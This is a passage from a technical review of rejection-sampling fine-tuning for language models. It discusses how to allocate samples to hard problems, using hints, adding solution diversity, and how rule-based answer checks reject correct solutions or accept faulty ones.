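which is highest when *A* is 1/(*n* + 1). After eight attempts per problem, one more is most likely to add a new problem to the dataset if the acceptance rate is around 11%. After a thousand attempts, the best target is a problem with a rate of 0.1%. Xiong, Xu and colleagues had eight attempts per problem on average, and Tong and colleagues had about 10,000. Bae (2026), in *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?*, likewise reports from related work on language models that, when answers are simply right or wrong, another attempt is worth most at intermediate difficulty. The larger the budget, the harder the problems that count as intermediate.

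#### Sampling until enough attempts succeed

A short test phase can misjudge the problems that most need extra samples. If a problem's acceptance rate *A* is 0.01, there is a 92% chance that eight test samples all fail, which makes the estimated rate zero. Xiong, Ye and colleagues raise this objection to two-stage methods such as GVM-RAFT. One version of their own method, Reinforce-Ada, avoids the estimate by sampling each problem in small batches until enough attempts have succeeded or the problem reaches a cap. If one success is enough, the expected number of attempts without a cap is 1/*A*, so harder problems get more attempts.

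Xiong, Ye and colleagues used reinforcement learning to test sampling each problem until enough attempts succeed. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO reached an average accuracy of 45.3% with four samples per problem and 46.1% with eight. Sampling until enough attempts succeeded, with a cap of 32 and four samples used for each update, also reached 46.1%, but each update took 228 seconds, compared with 102 for GRPO with four samples. A variant that also waited for enough failures reached 47.6%, but RFT doesn't use failures. The researchers had removed every problem that the starting model failed in all of 16 attempts, so the experiment gives little evidence about the hardest problems.

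#### Raising the budget in stages

A simpler scheme samples in stages, with each later stage covering only the problems that are still unsolved. In *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) draw 2 samples for every problem, 10 more for those with no correct solution, and 100 more for those that still have none. For the three example problems, this takes an average of 2.1, 8.3 and 100 attempts and yields an average of 1.9, 2.5 and 1.0 accepted solutions. The numbers of accepted solutions are nearly balanced, and the scheme doesn't require estimating success rates. However, the hard problem still gets no accepted solution 32% of the time.

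The scheme's benefit is unclear. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on these samples alone raised accuracy on TabMWP, a set of word problems with tables, from 90.6% to 95.1%. It lowered accuracy on the competition set AMC23 from 50.0% to 42.5% and changed the MATH500 score by only 0.2 points. Liu and colleagues did not compare the scheme with equal sampling, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the stages.

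*EvoCUA* (2026) also describes staged budgets, in RFT for an agent that operates a computer. It uses a list of increasing budgets, each with a required success rate that falls as the budget grows. Each task gets the smallest budget at which the model meets the required rate, so tasks that the model handles reliably use few attempts.

### Hints for problems that sampling does not solve

Giving the model a hint can take much less compute than sampling until it succeeds unaided. In an early example, STaR, the prompt marks the correct answer and the model explains why it is correct, which Zelikman and colleagues call rationalisation. For a question about where people put grapes just before checking out, the prompt marks "grocery cart". They also tried this on addition. The original model got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, but after 16 rounds with rationalisation, it solved 89.5% of sums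 with up to five digits.

Checking the final answer hardly tests the reasoning when the prompt already contains that answer, because the model can copy it after any argument. In preliminary experiments, Yao and colleagues found that models given the answer often wrote wrong reasoning and still stated the correct result.

Ding and colleagues compared this kind of hint with three others, which they call Socratic guidance. Over four rounds, they used hints to resample the problems that the model solved in fewer than half of its eight samples. One hint showed the model the full reference solution. Another gave it a 70-billion-parameter model's comments on its failed attempt. The last gave it the opening steps of the reference solution to complete, adding a step after each failure. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, with accuracy averaged over three benchmarks whose training problems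 were in the data. Ordinary fine-tuning on the original solutions scored 37.3%.

| Treatment of hard problems | Samples drawn | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra samples | 240,000 | 68.6% | 36.9% |
| Up to 64 extra samples | 850,000 | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Up to 128 extra samples | 1,260,000 | 88.7% | 37.6% |
| Answer as hint | 310,000 | 98.5% | 38.7% |
| Full solution as hint | 290,000 | 99.8% | 39.1% |
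| Comments from a larger model | 310,000 | 97.3% | 39.3% |
| Opening steps as hint | 320,000 | 90.2% | 41.6% |

All four types of hint beat unaided sampling while using about a third as many samples. Giving the model the opening steps of a solution produced the lowest coverage but the highest accuracy, and came first on three of the four models tested, probably because the model still had to do part of the reasoning. When it saw the full solution, it tended to skip steps, which Ding and colleagues call hint short-cutting.

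Increasing the number of extra unaided samples from 64 to 128 raised coverage for all four models, but accuracy on MATH fell from 14.4% to 9.7% for Llama 3 8B and from 33.1% to 25.8% for DeepSeekMath 7B. Accuracy hardly changed for the other two models. Ding and colleagues do not explain the drop.

Hints that give the opening steps of a reference solution also limit variety, because the model usually continues with the same approach. The hard problems they add to the data are therefore solved mostly by the reference method. Prompts that suggest a strategy without giving any steps can also raise success on hard problems, and they leave more room for other approaches.

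TRACE, a related reinforcement learning technique, needs no reference solution. According to *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), it divides its samples between whole problems and the model's own partly finished attempts, so that the model can restart from an intermediate point.

### Why false acceptances collect on hard problems

Like equal weighting, extra sampling on hard problems gives faulty solutions more influence. Let *p* be the share of attempts that solve a problem with sound reasoning, and let *f* be the share of all other attempts that pass the check anyway. Then the share of accepted solutions that are false acceptances is

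$$\frac{f(1-p)}{p+f(1-p)}$$

The next table assumes that *f* is 0.5% and that a developer uses DART-Math's uniform target of 40 accepted solutions, without a cap.

| True success rate *p* | False acceptances among accepted solutions | Expected attempts | False acceptances in the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.06% | 44 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 1.2% | 132 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 4.3% | 383 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 33% | 2,680 | 13 |
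| 0.001 | 83% | 6,670 | 33 |
| 0 | 100% | 8,000 | 40 |

The formula does not include the number of attempts, so drawing more samples adds more false acceptances to the dataset without changing their proportion. The bottom row shows the worst case, a problem that the model cannot solve. A rule that samples until enough solutions pass will eventually fill the quota for such a problem entirely with wrong solutions. Capping the number of attempts at 2,048 reduces the number of faulty solutions from 40 to about ten.

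*f* depends on how easily a model can guess the answer. On a multiple-choice question with five options, as in CommonsenseQA, random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. If *f* is 0.2 and the true success rate is 0.01, 95% of accepted solutions are faulty. Zelikman and colleagues warn that models produce many poor explanations on tasks where a guess is likely to be correct. Long expressions and large numbers are much harder to guess.

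None of the experiments in this section measured how many faulty solutions the extra sampling added to the training data. Tong and colleagues judged solutions by their final answers alone, so the quality of the reasoning in their Level 5 data is unknown. The gains on the weaker models suggest that the sound solutions helped more than the faulty ones hurt. Faulty solutions might explain part of the losses that Ding and colleagues saw with 128 extra samples, and part of the poor result when HS-STaR resampled only the hardest problems, but neither study tested this.

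### When to sample more, give a hint or drop the problem

Whether a problem should get more samples depends on how far its success rate exceeds *f*, the rate at which wrong attempts pass the filter. If *f* is 0.5%, false acceptances make up less than a tenth of the accepted solutions as long as the model truly solves the problem in at least 4.3% of attempts. For problems with success rates between 4.3% and about 50%, which plain RFT underrepresents, extra samples add mostly sound solutions. On easier problems, a few samples already supply enough solutions, and more are useful mainly for finding other methods.

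When a problem's acceptance rate is below about 4%, each accepted solution needs a check of its reasoning as well as its answer. At a rate of 0.5%, for example, a problem may have a few sound solutions or none, because an *f* of 0.5% would produce the same acceptance rate even if the model never solved the problem.

Developers should not give up on a problem after a few failures. A model that solves a problem 31% of the time will still fail eight times in a row 5% of the time. In Chaudhry's mixed training set, 20 of the 100 problems had no correct answer in eight attempts, which excluded them from a second set chosen for its mixture of successes and failures. After the full 192 samples, only five problems had no accepted solution, so at least 15 of the 20 eventually got one, although some of those solutions may have been lucky guesses.

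A hundred failures in a row are stronger evidence, since they make a success rate above 3% unlikely. The developer should first check the reference answer, because a wrong one can produce the same run of failures as a problem the model can't solve. If the answer is right and a worked solution exists, its opening steps are the best-supported hint. Giving the model only the answer is riskier, and the model's reasoning then has to be checked separately.

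Without a worked solution or a reliable way to check the steps, dropping the problem is safer. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), which trains models for robots and other physical agents, leaves out every problem with no successful sample, partly to avoid training on faulty attempts. It keeps all problems with mixed results and a limited share of those that the model always solves. In self-training, the developer can try the dropped problems again in the next round, when the model may be able to solve some of them.

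## Getting different solution methods for the same problem

Drawing more samples brings more problems into the training data, but the extra solutions to any one problem mostly repeat the model's most common method. For example, if a model's correct solutions to a problem use four methods, in proportions of 90%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.1%, then four correct solutions contain 1.4 different methods on average, 16 contain 1.9, 64 contain 2.5, and 256 contain 3.1. Each fourfold increase in the number of correct solutions adds only about 0.6 of a method.

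Yuan and colleagues saw a similar slowdown on GSM8K. Their 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's correct solutions to each question included 3.94 different calculations on average with 50 samples and 5.25 with 100. The 33-billion-parameter model was right more often, with 88.7 of its 100 samples correct on average, but these included only 2.78 different calculations. Yuan and colleagues think it had memorised the human-written solutions to the training questions, which would help explain why it gained nothing from its own samples.

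*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares four models' strategies for solving problems with a set of human strategies from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. All four models usually got the right answer, but each found fewer valid strategies than the human set contains, especially in geometry and number theory. Repeated runs on 20 of the problems turned up more strategies, with diminishing returns, but did not close the gap. The models also found some valid strategies that the human set lacks, mostly in combinatorics and probability.

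### Wording and method

In the ticket example, solutions A and C differ only in wording, while B uses another method. Common measures of variety count distinct word sequences or compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. According to *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), these measures do not reliably capture differences in approach. The paper instead uses GPT-5.2, a language model, to group the correct solutions to each problem by approach.

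The test covers 469 MATH problems with at least three correct approaches, because a problem with only one reasonable approach can't show whether a model varies its methods. The number of groups depends on how different two approaches must be for the judge to separate them, so counts from studies with different judges may not be comparable.

### Keeping one solution for each calculation

Yuan and colleagues used a simpler test to remove repeats from their training data. Their models put each calculation between double angle brackets. A program joins each solution's calculations into one string without spaces, then keeps one solution for each distinct string. If two solutions share a string, it keeps the one whose wording differs more from the other solutions it has kept.

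This shrank the dataset from about 400,000 examples to 47,000 with little effect on accuracy. The table shows GSM8K results for 100 samples per question.

| Model | Human-written solutions only | All accepted solutions added | One per distinct calculation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9% | 43.6% | 41.7% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41.6% | 46.7% | 47.5% |
| LLaMA 13B | 43.0% | 46.9% | 49.1% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 50.0% | 53.7% | 54.8% |

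Three of the four models did better on the smaller set, so most of the repeats added nothing. That does not prove that the variety of the remaining solutions helped. Yuan and colleagues also trained LLaMA 7B on what appears to be an eighth of the full set, which would be about as many examples as the set without repeats. That run scored 41.1%, only 0.6 points below the run without repeats.

Pooling samples from several models increased variety more. Taking 100 samples from each of four models produced a combined 12.84 different calculations per question. If the 7-billion-parameter model's count had kept growing at the rate seen between 50 and 100 samples, 400 samples from it alone would have produced about nine. Models trained on the pooled data also found more different calculations for new questions. Part of their gain in accuracy may come from the larger dataset and from samples written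 by stronger models.

#### What the calculation test cannot see

The test counts trivial changes as new solutions. One question asks how much someone who earns $12 an hour makes in 50 minutes of babysitting. Yuan and colleagues show five solutions that the test counts as different. Two work out the pay per minute and differ only in writing 0.2 × 50 or 50 × 0.2. Another two differ only in a pair of brackets. A person would probably see two methods, finding the pay per minute and finding what fraction of an hour 50 minutes is. Yuan and colleagues count reordered calculations as different on purpose, to teach the model that the order doesn't matter.

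The test also counts two solutions as the same when they do the same arithmetic for different reasons. It doesn't work on proofs or programs, which have no list of marked calculations to compare.

More seriously, removing repeats increases the share of faulty solutions. A faulty solution that reaches the right answer by luck often contains unusual calculations, so the test keeps it while discarding dozens of copies of a sound one. Suppose 50 accepted solutions contain five distinct sets of calculations, one of which appears only in a single faulty solution. Keeping one solution per set raises the faulty share from 2% to 20%.

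Yuan and colleagues' examples include such solutions. In one question, 8 more students want to join a class of 8. A quarter of the newcomers drop out and then 2 more students leave, so 12 remain. One accepted solution subtracts a quarter of all 16 students and ignores the 2 who left later, which also gives 12. Another gets the class size wrong and later adds 10 students for no reason, which brings the total back to 12. Yuan and colleagues consider the accepted solutions similar in quality to human-written ones, but these two would teach a model bad reasoning.

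### Asking for several strategies before solving

Removing repeats from the solutions a model has already written cannot add new ones. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, instead ask the model to plan several approaches before it solves the problem. Their main experiment uses Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on competitive programming. They trained it only on frontier problems, defined as those it solved in at most 2 of 64 independent attempts. The training collection, Cobalt, had 1,833 such problems.

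The procedure has four steps:

1. The model reads a problem and describes four approaches in prose, without code.
2. In four separate calls, it receives the problem and one of the approaches, with instructions to reason as if it had thought of the approach itself.
3. A program discards answers that mention the supplied approach, runs the others on the problem's tests, and keeps those that pass.
4. The model trains on the original problem paired with each remaining answer. The training data leaves out the planning prompt, and at test time the model sees only the problem.

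Gurung and colleagues compare two prompts for the first step. With Verbalized Sampling (VS), the model gives four approaches and estimates how probable each one is. With GROOT, it first writes a decision tree whose main branches are fundamentally different strategies and whose smaller branches are choices within a strategy, such as which data structure to use. The model then picks four complete paths through the tree, balancing variety against the chance of success, and describes each as a plan. Any two GROOT plans must differ in at least one decision on the tree, while the VS prompt doesn't require any particular difference between approaches.

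The next table gives results on frontier problems, averaged over LiveCodeBench and OJBench, two benchmarks that the training data did not include.

| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| 4 independent samples per problem | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| 64 independent samples per problem | 0.2% | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| 4 GROOT samples per problem | 1.4% | 6.7% | 15.5% |
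| 4 VS samples per problem | 1.8% | 7.6% | 17.5% |
| 4 GROOT samples, incorrect ones only | 1.1% | 5.0% | 12.8% |
| 4 VS samples, incorrect ones only | 1.1% | 5.4% | 14.8% |

Training on four planned samples per problem raised pass@64 to about three times the base model's level, while training on 64 independent samples barely changed it. The gain carried over to a story-planning task, in which the model planned the next 200 or so words of a novel. Gurung and colleagues counted a plan as good if it made the real text at least 15% easier for the base model to predict. The model trained on planned samples produced at least one good plan in 32 tries for 4.1% of passages, compared with 2.0% for the base model and 2.1% for the model trained on independent samples.

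#### Training only on incorrect solutions

The last two rows of the table come from a variant that trains only on programs that failed the tests. Its models still did better than the model trained on correct solutions from 64 independent samples.

The incorrect sets were much larger than the correct ones because nearly all attempts at frontier problems fail. Four samples for each of 1,833 problems give at most about 7,100 incorrect GROOT solutions, compared with 220 correct ones. Size alone does not explain the result, since training on a similar number of incorrect independent samples gave a pass@64 of only 5.5%. A program can also fail the tests because it is too slow or mishandles a rare input, so the reasoning in some of the incorrect solutions is probably mostly sound.

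For both prompts, training on correct solutions still gave a pass@64 that was 2.7 points higher than training on incorrect ones. Someone with a reliable check therefore has no reason to train on the solutions that fail it, but the result suggests that the planned solutions teach the model something other than correct answers.

#### Possible explanations for the gain

The number of correct solutions doesn't explain the gain from GROOT's prompts. With four samples per problem, GROOT solved 155 of the training problems and independent sampling solved 42. But the set from 64 independent samples per problem contained 749 correct solutions, more than three times as many as the GROOT set, and training on it helped much less. The extra planning call doesn't explain the gain either. It adds about a quarter to the compute, and even doubling the number of independent samples to eight gave a pass@64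 of only 5.3%.

The choice of test problems exaggerates the difference. Frontier problems are those the base model nearly always fails, so a model that fails on different problems has an advantage there even if it is no better overall. On the full benchmarks, training on VS samples still raised pass@64 from 34.3% to 42.0%, but pass@1 fell from 21.8% to 20.9%. GROOT gave similar figures.

Longer answers may explain another part. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, 28% of the GROOT-trained model's answers and 33% of the VS-trained model's were cut off on Cobalt training problems, compared with about 3% for the base model and the model trained on independent samples. Training on the planned data appears to have made the models write much more, and extra reasoning can help on hard problems even when the method stays the same. The experiment gives each model the same number of attempts but not the same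 number of tokens, so it cannot separate the effect of longer reasoning from the effect of different methods.

Gurung and colleagues also did not count the methods in their training data, and one of their examples suggests that varied plans do not always lead to varied programs. The problem asks how many of up to 200,000 trains run entirely within a given stretch of railway, and repeats the question for up to 100,000 stretches. When asked directly, the model failed all eight times, and the attempt they show checks every train for every stretch, which can take 20 billion checks. Three of the four GROOT programs passed. One of them came from a plan for the same exhaustive check, which the plan described as too slow. The program instead sorted the trains and used an efficient data structure.

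The results also come from small models. A second small model, Nvidia's Nemotron3-Nano-4B, showed the same pattern, with its pass@64 on frontier problems rising from 9.8% to 19.9% with GROOT and 20.8% with VS. The best result from independent samples was 14.9%. Each of these models was trained only once, so the exact figures are less certain. On the hardest OJBench problems, GROOT barely changed Qwen's pass@64, which was 2.4% compared with 2.0% for the base model. Asking for more strategies probably doesn't help when the model can't carry out any of them.

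### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to get more varied samples. When Yuan and colleagues raised it from 0.7 to 1.0 for their 33-billion-parameter model, the number of different calculations per question rose from 2.78 to 4.77, while the number of correct samples fell only from 88.7 to 82.4.

Raising the temperature has limited benefit because it affects every token. It makes an unusual first step more likely, but also makes mistakes more likely in the arithmetic or code that follows. With four independent samples per problem, Gurung and colleagues' model solved 42 training problems at a temperature of 0.85, 64 at 1.5 and only 34 at 2.5. Training on the samples drawn at 1.5 raised pass@64 on the held-out frontier problems from 5.2% to 8.0% with four samples per problem and from 5.3% to 9.2% with eight, but these results were still well below those for planned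 samples.

When a model plans and solves in separate calls, each call can use a different temperature. Raising the planning temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the number of problems GROOT solved from 146 to 169, while solving temperatures above 1.0 reduced the number solved. A developer can therefore make the choice of strategy more random while using a lower temperature to write the code.

### Adding random vectors to the prompt

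*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) presents a method that makes the start of a solution more random without raising the temperature. A language model converts each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers. The method adds random vectors, typically 10 to 20, after the prompt. It draws new ones for each sample from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the numbers in the model's token vectors.

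The effect fades as the solution gets longer. When a model computes its next token, it divides its attention (a set of weights that add up to 1) among everything before that token. The share that goes to the random vectors is

$$w=\frac{L}{L+n\,e^{g}}$$

where *L* is the number of random vectors, *n* is the number of ordinary tokens and *g* measures how strongly the model favours ordinary tokens over random vectors. If *g* is zero and there are 20 random vectors, their share is 17% after 100 ordinary tokens and 2% after 1,000. The vectors can therefore change the opening steps while leaving later steps mostly undisturbed. Unlike temperature, they can also change which tokens the model ranks highest.

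In a test on 500 MATH problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 73.3% correctly with random vectors at a temperature of 1. Without the vectors, it answered 20.8% correctly at a temperature of 2 and 1.4% at a temperature of 3. The vectors' effect on the first token's probabilities was between the effects of those two higher temperatures. The solutions generated with the vectors also formed more widely separated groups, but the comparison used embeddings, so some of the separation may reflect wording rather than method.

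*From Noise to Diversity* also applies the technique to RFT. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model generated eight samples for each of 32,737 problems that it had solved at most once in four attempts.

| | Coverage | Acceptance rate | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary samples | 23.8% | 5.5% | 42.1% |
| Samples with random vectors | 49.7% | 17.5% | 43.8% |

The model averaged 40.3% on the five benchmarks before training, so the random vectors nearly doubled the gain from RFT. They also tripled the number of correct solutions, and the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from that larger dataset. As with the frontier problems, the comparison favours any change to the sampling, because the hard set contains only problems that ordinary sampling had failed to solve. This bias matters less to a developer who wants to add these problems to the training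 data, since the new solutions are useful even if another change to the sampling would also have found them.

### Clustering solutions and rotating the training target

A developer who already has correct solutions by several methods can choose which ones to train on. In *MusaCoder*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) do this for GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on graphics chips. When they kept only the best correct program for each task in preliminary experiments, the model's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell to about a tenth of its earlier level. This concerned them because the next training stage, reinforcement learning, needs varied attempts to learn from.

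To address this, they kept all the correct programs and grouped them by structure, using code similarity, the syntax tree, the number of kernels, how the program divides work among threads, and features such as shared memory. They then took representatives from each group, four to eight programs per task in total. In each epoch (one pass through the training data), the model trained on one program drawn at random from each task's set.

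Rotating the target in this way gives every solved task equal weight and lets a rare method count about as much as a common one. If a method accounts for 2% of a task's correct programs but supplies one of its five representatives, its share of that task's training data rises to 20%. If an equally rare but faulty program passes the tests and is chosen as a representative, its share rises just as much.

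Cheng and colleagues say that the approach prevents the rapid loss of entropy, but they do not report how much clustering or rotation changes accuracy. Over the whole supervised stage, the share of tasks their 9-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 23.6% to 69.6%. That stage also included large amounts of other training data, so the gain is only weak evidence of what clustering contributed.

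### Choosing an approach

The first step is to check whether the accepted solutions already contain several methods. A developer can have a language model group the solutions to a few dozen problems by approach, then check some of the groups by hand. If the solutions do contain several methods, clustering is the natural choice because it needs no new samples. For mathematics, *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) describes a related option, which scores how much solutions differ in their reasoning and selects three for each problem.

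If nearly all the solutions use one method, or the model rarely solves the problem, planning prompts are the best-supported option. Four plans per problem seem to be enough, since Gurung and colleagues got no improvement from eight. GROOT suits tasks that divide into clear decisions, such as choosing an algorithm. VS is simpler and did slightly better before any reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen model that started from GROOT data had the highest pass@64, at 18.0%, compared with 16.0% for VS and 10.9% for independent samples. For Nemotron, the starting data made little difference after reinforcement learning.

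A moderately higher temperature is worth trying first because it requires no new prompts. The developer can raise it in steps on a small set of problems and stop when the number of solved problems begins to fall. Random vectors are another option for hard problems, but they require direct access to the model's input vectors, which most commercial interfaces don't provide. Pooling samples from several models of similar strength also adds variety.

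These techniques matter most when the trained model will get several attempts at each problem or go on to reinforcement learning. If users will see only one answer, the drop in pass@1 on the full programming benchmarks is a reason to test the model on ordinary problems as well as hard ones. With any of these techniques, groups with only one accepted solution need the closest check, because that solution may use a rare method or contain a mistake and have been accepted by luck.

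## Checking final answers by rule: correct solutions lost to format and notation

A solution that uses a rare method still has to pass the filter. If an answer check can't find the final answer or match it to the reference answer, the filter discards the solution, however good its reasoning.

### How an answer check works

A program checks an answer in three steps. First, it finds the final answer in the text. The model is usually instructed to put this answer in a box with a command in LaTeX, the markup language models use for formulas. The program then normalises the answer by removing differences that don't affect its meaning, such as extra spaces or dollar signs. Finally, it compares the result with the reference answer. The simplest programs compare the two character by character. Others compare numerical values or use computer algebra to test whether two expressions are equal.

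A correct answer can fail at any of these steps. The first row of the table below is solution C from the ticket example, and the other rows are examples from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025).

| Step | Reference answer | Model's answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 84 | eighty-four euros | No box and no digits |
| Normalising | `\frac{32}{9}` | `\dfrac{32}{9}` | The same fraction in larger type |
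| Normalising | 18.8° | 18.8 | Missing unit |
| Comparing | (−∞, −5) | *k* < −5 | An interval written as an inequality |
| Comparing | 600/7 | 85.71 | A fraction written as a rounded decimal |
| Comparing | A stopped clock shows the correct time more often. | stopped | A shorter reply in words |

No single tolerance for rounding works for every answer. The decimal 0.333 differs from 1/3 by one part in a thousand, so a check that tolerates this difference also accepts 1,001 when the answer is 1,000. A stricter tolerance of one part in 10,000 rejects 0.333 but still accepts 10,001 for 10,000. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) found that one of four checks accepted every answer that was off by one once the reference answer reached 10,000. Requiring an exact match whenever the reference answer is a whole number avoids these off-by-one errors.

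A wrong reference answer does more damage than any of these mismatches. If someone had entered 120 as the answer to the ticket problem, the check would reject all three correct solutions and keep only D, which is wrong. Better parsing can't fix this, because the program is comparing the answers correctly.

Filtering also discards correct reasoning when a solution reaches the length limit before its final answer. This mainly affects hard problems and methods that take many steps, and solutions were often cut off this way in the models that Gurung and colleagues trained on planned samples. Raising the limit for every sample can take a lot of compute, since some long attempts only repeat themselves without making progress. A developer can instead continue only the unfinished solutions from where they stopped.

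### How many correct answers rule-based checks reject

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checks on samples from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the reference, and its judgments agreed closely with those of two people on 1,000 examples. At least 99% of the answers each check accepted were correct. The table shows each check's recall, the share of correct answers it accepted, for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions. The last row comes from a separate test on WebInstruct-Verified, which covers physics, finance and other subjects.

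| Dataset | verl (string matching) | Qwen-Math (LaTeX parsing) | Math-Verify (LaTeX parsing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepScaleR | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| ORZ-Math | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 35% | 58% | 47% |

Average recall on the four mathematics datasets was 86% for string matching and 92% to 93% for the two checks that parse LaTeX. The checks therefore discarded an average of 7% to 14% of correct answers on these datasets, and roughly half or more outside mathematics.

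Recall was also lower for answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to difficult questions that only the stronger models can solve and whose answers are harder to check. If so, a developer who switches to a stronger teacher for distillation will lose a larger share of the teacher's correct solutions unless the check also improves.

#### What the 38.5% in TinyV measures

Xu and colleagues measured how many of the answers rejected by a common rule-based check, Prime Verifier, were in fact correct. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions to generate four solutions to each of about 250,000 problems in the Big-Math collection. Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 of the solutions that had a boxed answer. Two language models then graded these answers, and Xu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if both marked it correct.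 By this test, 87,000 of the rejected answers, or 38.5%, were correct. A manual review of 200 of them found one mistake.

At most 774,000 of about a million samples passed the check, so it rejected at least 10% of the correct answers that had a box. The 38.5% figure doesn't measure this rate. The 10% minimum is in line with the mathematics results from Huang and colleagues. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checks, cites a similar rate of 10.4% on MATH-500, where the check accepted no wrong answers.

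The count leaves out correct solutions without a boxed answer, so the total loss was probably larger. But the definition of a correct answer was generous, accepting 1.3% for 1.27%, for example, which a stricter teacher might mark wrong.

Correct answers were most often rejected because the model's answer or the reference contained ordinary language. Differences in formatting were the next most common cause, followed by differences in notation. In a group of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejected answers were correct. The two judges also exposed three problems whose reference answers were wrong.

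#### Large differences between answer types

In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined 50,000 answers from many subjects that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A rule-based check built on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2% of them. It did worst on lists and on answers in words, and it also failed on multiple-choice questions when the model wrote out the option's text without its letter. The losses were especially large in physics and engineering, and smaller in economics, where more answers have a fixed form.

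One rejected answer gave the work as 4.9 newton-metres, which is equal to the reference answer of 4.9 joules. Another gave two gas pressures in a full sentence and wrote 26.32 where the reference had 26.3.

Huang and colleagues measured Math-Verify's recall at 47% on WebInstruct-Verified, the question collection that Ma and colleagues had built. The two studies used different models to write and judge the answers, and may have used different settings for the check. A developer can't assume that a recall figure from a paper applies to another dataset.

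#### The same library with different settings

Xin measured how much the settings matter by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve their mathematical meaning, such as adding a space or replacing a fraction with an equal one. Any rejection of such a rewrite must be a mistake, so the audit needed no judge. Each check's official score counts only the kinds of rewrite it is designed to handle. The last column gives the score across all the rewrites, calculated from Xin's reported rejection rates.

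| Check | Accepted, of rewrites it should handle | Accepted, of all rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath's text normaliser | 95.2% | 87% |
| Text, then numbers, then computer algebra | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 42% |

The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on half of the rewrites. Trivial differences caused most of the failures. For example, both settings accept `\frac{1}{2}` but reject it when it is followed by a full stop. The check that uses computer algebra never rejected a rewrite it could parse, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites, and a filter that keeps only confirmed matches would discard those too.

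These percentages show that a developer can tell little about what a filter accepts from the name of the library it uses. They are not estimates of how many solutions a developer will lose, because models produce the rewrites less often than the audit did.

### Problems that only look hard

False rejections tend to fall on the same problems, because a reference answer in an awkward form can make the check fail every time. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found a correlation of 0.53 between a check's failures on eight samples for the same problem, although the problems' difficulty may explain part of it. If a check rejects 10% of correct answers at random, a problem with eight correct solutions almost never loses all of them. If the rejections instead fall entirely on one problem in ten, those problems drop out of the training data.

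Xu and colleagues saw a milder version of this during reinforcement learning on 5,000 difficult problems with eight samples each. Early in training, the rule-based check accepted no solution for about 50% of the problems, while the language-model judges accepted none for only 35%. In RFT, the rule-based check would therefore cover 50% of the problems instead of a possible 65%. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary problems, because the researchers chose these for their low measured success rates, which are more likely when answers are hard to check.

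Such problems can waste much of an adaptive sampling budget. Suppose a model solves a problem 80% of the time, but the check accepts only 5% of its correct answers. Only 4% of samples are then accepted, so DART-Math's uniform rule would draw about 1,000 samples to collect 40 accepted solutions, even though the first 50 samples would contain about 40 correct ones. A developer can catch this by reading a few rejected answers before drawing more samples for a problem that seems hard.

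### Filters on readability and length

Some filters discard solutions because of how they are written, even when the final answer is right. When DeepSeek built the RFT data for R1, it removed solutions with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. Removing messy solutions helps more in RFT than in reinforcement learning, because RFT trains the model to reproduce the text of each accepted solution, while reinforcement learning gives it only a numerical reward.

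Filtering solutions by format often filters them by content too. A ban on code blocks removes solutions that work through many cases with a short program. A limit on paragraph length is more likely to remove long, careful arguments than quick calculations, so it probably affects hard problems most. A rule against mixed languages discards solutions that switch languages partway through, whatever method they use.

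Length can also affect the score directly. In their reinforcement learning runs, Ma and colleagues subtracted up to half a point from a correct answer if its length differed from the reference's. This discourages rambling, but it also penalises a correct reply written as a full sentence. If a developer used the same score to choose the best sample for each problem in RFT, a short answer would always beat an equally correct longer one.

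Reformatting a solution keeps reasoning that would be lost if the solution were discarded. A language model can translate passages that are in another language and break up long paragraphs, and a program can then check that the calculations and final answer haven't changed. This takes extra compute, so it makes most sense for problems with few accepted solutions.

### Random and systematic false rejections

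Random false rejections affect every method equally, so on average they don't change the mixture of methods, as calculated earlier. If a check rejects 10% of correct solutions at random, drawing 11% more samples makes up for the loss.

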